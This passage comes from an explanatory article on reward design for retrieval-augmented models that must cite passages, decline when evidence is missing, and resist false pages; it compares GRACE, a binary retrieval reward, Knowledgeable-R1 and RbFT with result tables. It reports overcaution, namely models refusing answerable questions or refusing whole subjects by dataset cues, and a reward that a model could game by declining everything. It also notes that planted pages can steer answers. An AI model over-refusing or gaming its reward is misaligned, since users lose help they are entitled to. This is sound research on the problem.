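| No | Quotes passage 2, answers 1932 from memory | 0.5 |
| No | Quotes the travel page, answers 1923 | 0.5 |

A badly formatted response earns 0. If a response correctly states that the passages are insufficient, Zhao and colleagues don't score any answer that follows. A model that has memorized the date 1932 therefore does better by stating that the passages don't contain it than by attaching a plausible citation. Few of the rewards in earlier sections encourage this.

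The size of the reward for declining determines how cautious the model becomes. Let $p$ be the chance that the passages are sufficient, and suppose that a good quotation and answer together earn 1 extra point. The expected reward is then $0.5 + 2p$ for answering and $0.5 + (1-p)$ for declining, so the model should answer whenever $p$ is above 1/3. If correctly declining earned 3 points instead of 1, the threshold would rise to 0.6, and the model would refuse many questions that its passages probably answer. If declining earned nothing, the model should always answer.

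The methods that Zhao and colleagues compare include some that do poorly on answerable questions and others that do poorly on unanswerable ones. The table shows the percentage of answerable questions that each model got right and the percentage of unanswerable questions that it declined. All the models are versions of Qwen3-4B. ARENA is the earlier name of Ren and colleagues' citation method, which has no reward for declining, and TrustAlign trains on preference pairs. QASPER consists of questions about research papers.

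| Training | HotpotQA, answered | HotpotQA, declined | QASPER, answered | QASPER, declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting only | 89.5% | 60.8% | 78.8% | 42.2% |
| ARENA | 90.5% | 38.7% | 73.5% | 20.7% |
| TrustAlign | 11.5% | 96.6% | 36.8% | 61.0% |
| Fine-tuning on GRACE's data | 84.1% | 44.1% | 62.3% | 67.3% |
| GRACE | 91.6% | 66.2% | 74.3% | 74.9% |

TrustAlign's model gave very few unsupported answers, but it declined too often to be useful for most HotpotQA questions. ARENA declined too rarely, even less often than the untrained model. GRACE had the best balance between answering and declining, though it beat a good prompt by only a few points on HotpotQA. On QASPER, it declined far more of the unanswerable questions but got fewer of the answerable ones right. Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment once, so small differences may be due to chance.

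The labels can also be wrong, because the researchers count a question as unanswerable when the labelled evidence is missing, even if another passage contains the same fact. If the old newspaper also gives 1932, a model that correctly answers from it would lose reward for not declining.

The mix of training questions can cause needless refusals too. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models with GRPO on different mixtures. More unanswerable questions reduced unsupported answers but made the models refuse questions they could have answered, and more answerable questions did the reverse. When the two kinds came from different datasets, the models learned to recognize the dataset instead of checking the evidence. For instance, if every unanswerable example were about medicine, a model could earn the reward by refusing medical questions.

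They also tested 39 existing models on pairs of inputs that differed only in the key information. Most of the models answered too readily. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3.6-27B answered 57% of the questions whose evidence was insufficient and refused only 2% of those whose evidence was sufficient. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct had the opposite problem, answering 12% of the first group and refusing 48% of the second. Training both models on the same extra refusal data would therefore improve Qwen3.6-27B and make Olmo-3-7B-Instruct worse.

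### Checking answers against a separate collection

GRACE teaches a model to notice when evidence is missing, but the travel page appears to supply evidence. A reward can catch a false page by comparing the answer with documents that the model didn't use. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) introduced one such method, the binary retrieval-augmented reward. A program searches a document store for passages related to the response, and a judge model checks whether they contradict it. The response gets a reward of 0 if the judge finds any contradiction, and 1 otherwise.

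The models in these experiments answered from memory, and only the judge received documents. The results are therefore evidence about factual accuracy in general, not about how a model treats its passages. The table compares the binary reward with VeriScore, which measures the share of a response's claims that documents support. All figures are for Qwen3-8B.

| Measure | Before training | VeriScore reward | Binary reward |
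| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong short answers | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval (general requests) | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Average of ten tests of other skills | 61.6 | 59.6 | 62.2 |

In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6, so the model had mostly dropped false claims. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, it declined to answer 55% of them, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22% to 40%. However, the share of all questions that it answered correctly fell slightly, from about 20% to 18%.

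The model largely kept its other skills, including mathematics and coding. But Chen and colleagues stopped training when a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any test of those skills, so they used the same tests to help choose the model and to evaluate it. They applied the same rule to the model trained with VeriScore, which scored poorly on AlpacaEval, so the comparison between the two rewards is more persuasive than the absolute figures.

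The binary reward never penalizes "I don't know". An answer that is 90% likely to be right has an expected reward of 0.9, while declining always receives 1, so a model trained only to maximize the reward would decline everything. The penalty for drifting from the original model prevents this. When Chen and colleagues weakened that penalty, the model wrote short, uninformative responses. The strength of the penalty therefore affects how often the model declines, as the size of the refusal reward does in GRACE.

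The reward is also only as good as its store. The next table follows from the rule, assuming that the judge spots every contradiction.

| The store contains | Reward for 1932 | Reward for 1923 | Reward for "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the engineering record | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither page | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both pages | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the travel page | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Training fails to catch false claims when the document store lacks relevant pages, and it teaches the model to avoid subjects on which the pages conflict. If the only page about an event gives the wrong date, training pushes the model away from the correct date it had remembered. This is worse than following a false passage once, because the model may keep making the error after someone corrects the page.

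Chen and colleagues built their store from up to ten web pages per request, found by searching for the text of an existing response. The requests and responses came from logs of people's conversations with OpenAI models, so an error in a response could have led the search to pages with the same error. A retrieval-augmented system would need a store that is more reliable than the collection it searches. If both are copies of the open web, the travel page's date will probably be in each.

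### Obedience or suspicion?

Suppose a developer changes 1932 to 1957 in the engineering record and trains a model on the result. Rewarding the answer 1957 teaches the model to follow its passages, while rewarding 1932 teaches it to discount them. The input is the same in both cases, so the model can't work out from the passage which answer the developer wants.

Several projects reward a model for following the passage. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) provides 99,094 training examples in which a program has replaced the answer in a passage with another of the same type, such as a different person's name. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to 10,000 synthetic examples, apparently half of them with counterfactual passages. The counterfactual passages prevent the model from earning reward with facts it already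 knows.

*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) rewards the true answer instead. Its method, Knowledgeable-R1, addresses a problem ordinary GRPO has with false passages. Suppose a model can correctly answer 1932 from memory but writes 1923 whenever the travel page is in its input. Every rollout then gets a reward of 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing. Knowledgeable-R1 also samples answers to the question without passages and treats them as if the model had written them with the page in its input. With two rollouts of each kind, the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The 1932 answers get an advantage of +1, so training makes them more likely even when the travel page is in the input.

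If the document is right and the model's memory is wrong, answers from memory get a negative advantage. Knowledgeable-R1 can shrink this penalty to a hundredth of its size so that the model does not learn to ignore its memory.

In a test with adversarial passages, Knowledgeable-R1 answered 37.3% of questions correctly. A model trained using GRPO with passages answered 19.7% correctly, and a prompted model answered 8.1% correctly with the passages and 25.8% without them. The paper reports no loss of accuracy when the passages were correct. Knowledgeable-R1 is also trained to answer without documents, so part of its gain may come from better recall rather than better judgement of the passages.

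A model should follow its retrieved documents over its memory when someone maintains the collection and it is likely to be more current than the model. For example, a company wants its assistant to apply this month's refund policy, even if the model was trained on last year's. The model should also follow the document when the question is about the document itself, such as what a contract requires or what happens in a novel. However, anyone who can plant a page in the collection can then control the model's answer.

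Training a model to discount wrong documents suits the open web and facts that were settled before the model's training ended. It can protect a user from the wrong date on the travel page, but only if the model has learned the right one, as the *FutureBench* results on later events suggested. The model may also reject a true correction, such as the archive's change to 1933.

Neither policy is therefore a good default for every system. A developer could train the model to follow one or the other depending on the prompt. The target for "According to this record, when did the bridge open?" would be the passage's answer, and the target for "When did the bridge open?" would be the true answer. The developer could instead reward responses that give both dates and the source of each. This suits the many cases in which neither the developer nor the model can determine which date is right. The user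 still has to find out which is right, but can see that the sources conflict.

### From irrelevant passages to plausible falsehoods

Irrelevant distractors are easy to produce because a program can take them from other questions. Convincing false passages are harder to make, so it would help if training with irrelevant distractors also taught a model to resist convincing false passages.

It might not, because a model trained among irrelevant passages can succeed by looking for the one that contains an answer of the right type. If the travel page is the only passage with a date for the bridge, a model with this habit would choose that page. GRACE's training has the same limitation, because the page appears to supply the missing evidence.

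The experimental evidence is mostly indirect. *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation* (2025) trained models on inputs that included randomly chosen documents. The models coped better with the same kind of noise at test time, but not necessarily with a longer or unranked list of documents, and those changes are milder than adding a plausible but false document. *DACL-RAG* (2025) is more encouraging because its trained model kept its lead over other models when the researchers added either irrelevant or counterfactual documents. But that lead doesn't show that training on one kind of document made the model resistant to the other.

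Tu, Su and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed results in *RbFT*. They trained 3-billion-parameter models to label the defect in each passage and to answer correctly despite the defects. The passages had three kinds of defect, including false information. The table shows how often Llama-3.2-3B answered correctly when all five of its passages were defective.

| Training | On topic, no answer | Irrelevant | False |
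| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 16.9% | 7.1% | 9.0% |
| Labelling defects, answering from ordinary passages | 28.4% | 24.3% | 22.7% |
| Answering from defective passages | 28.9% | 25.4% | 30.3% |
| Both tasks | 31.1% | 28.2% | 33.8% |

The model in the second row had learned to label false passages but had never practised answering from them. It nearly matched the fully trained model on passages that were on topic but lacked the answer, but scored 11 points lower on false passages. Recognizing a false passage and disregarding it when answering seem to be partly separate skills, and practice with false passages clearly helped with the second. These results don't fully settle the question of transfer, because every trained version saw some false passages.

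One result suggests that these false passages were easier to resist than real mistakes would be. The fully trained model did better with five false passages than with five irrelevant ones, and better than the 26.5% that the untrained model reached with no passages. A small language model had written the false passages by replacing the answer in genuine ones. They may have contained traces of the true answer, or a style that the trained model could recognize and that a human writer's mistake would not have. The genuine text around the false answer could also have helped the model recall the true one, which is close to Tu and colleagues' explanation.

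Later work also treats irrelevant passages and factually wrong ones as different problems. *Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025), which trains a model to summarize retrieved documents, found that factual errors mattered more than irrelevant text and created separate training data for them. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) had models assess documents before answering. The models easily screened out passages from other questions, and the share of real evidence among the documents they selected rose from under half to about three quarters. They had more trouble separating the evidence from generated passages that asserted a plausible wrong answer, but the assessment still improved their answers.

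A cleaner test would train one model only on irrelevant passages and another only on false ones, then give both false passages written by people. Some of the questions should be ones the models can't answer from memory, so that they have to detect a problem in the passage itself or decline to answer.
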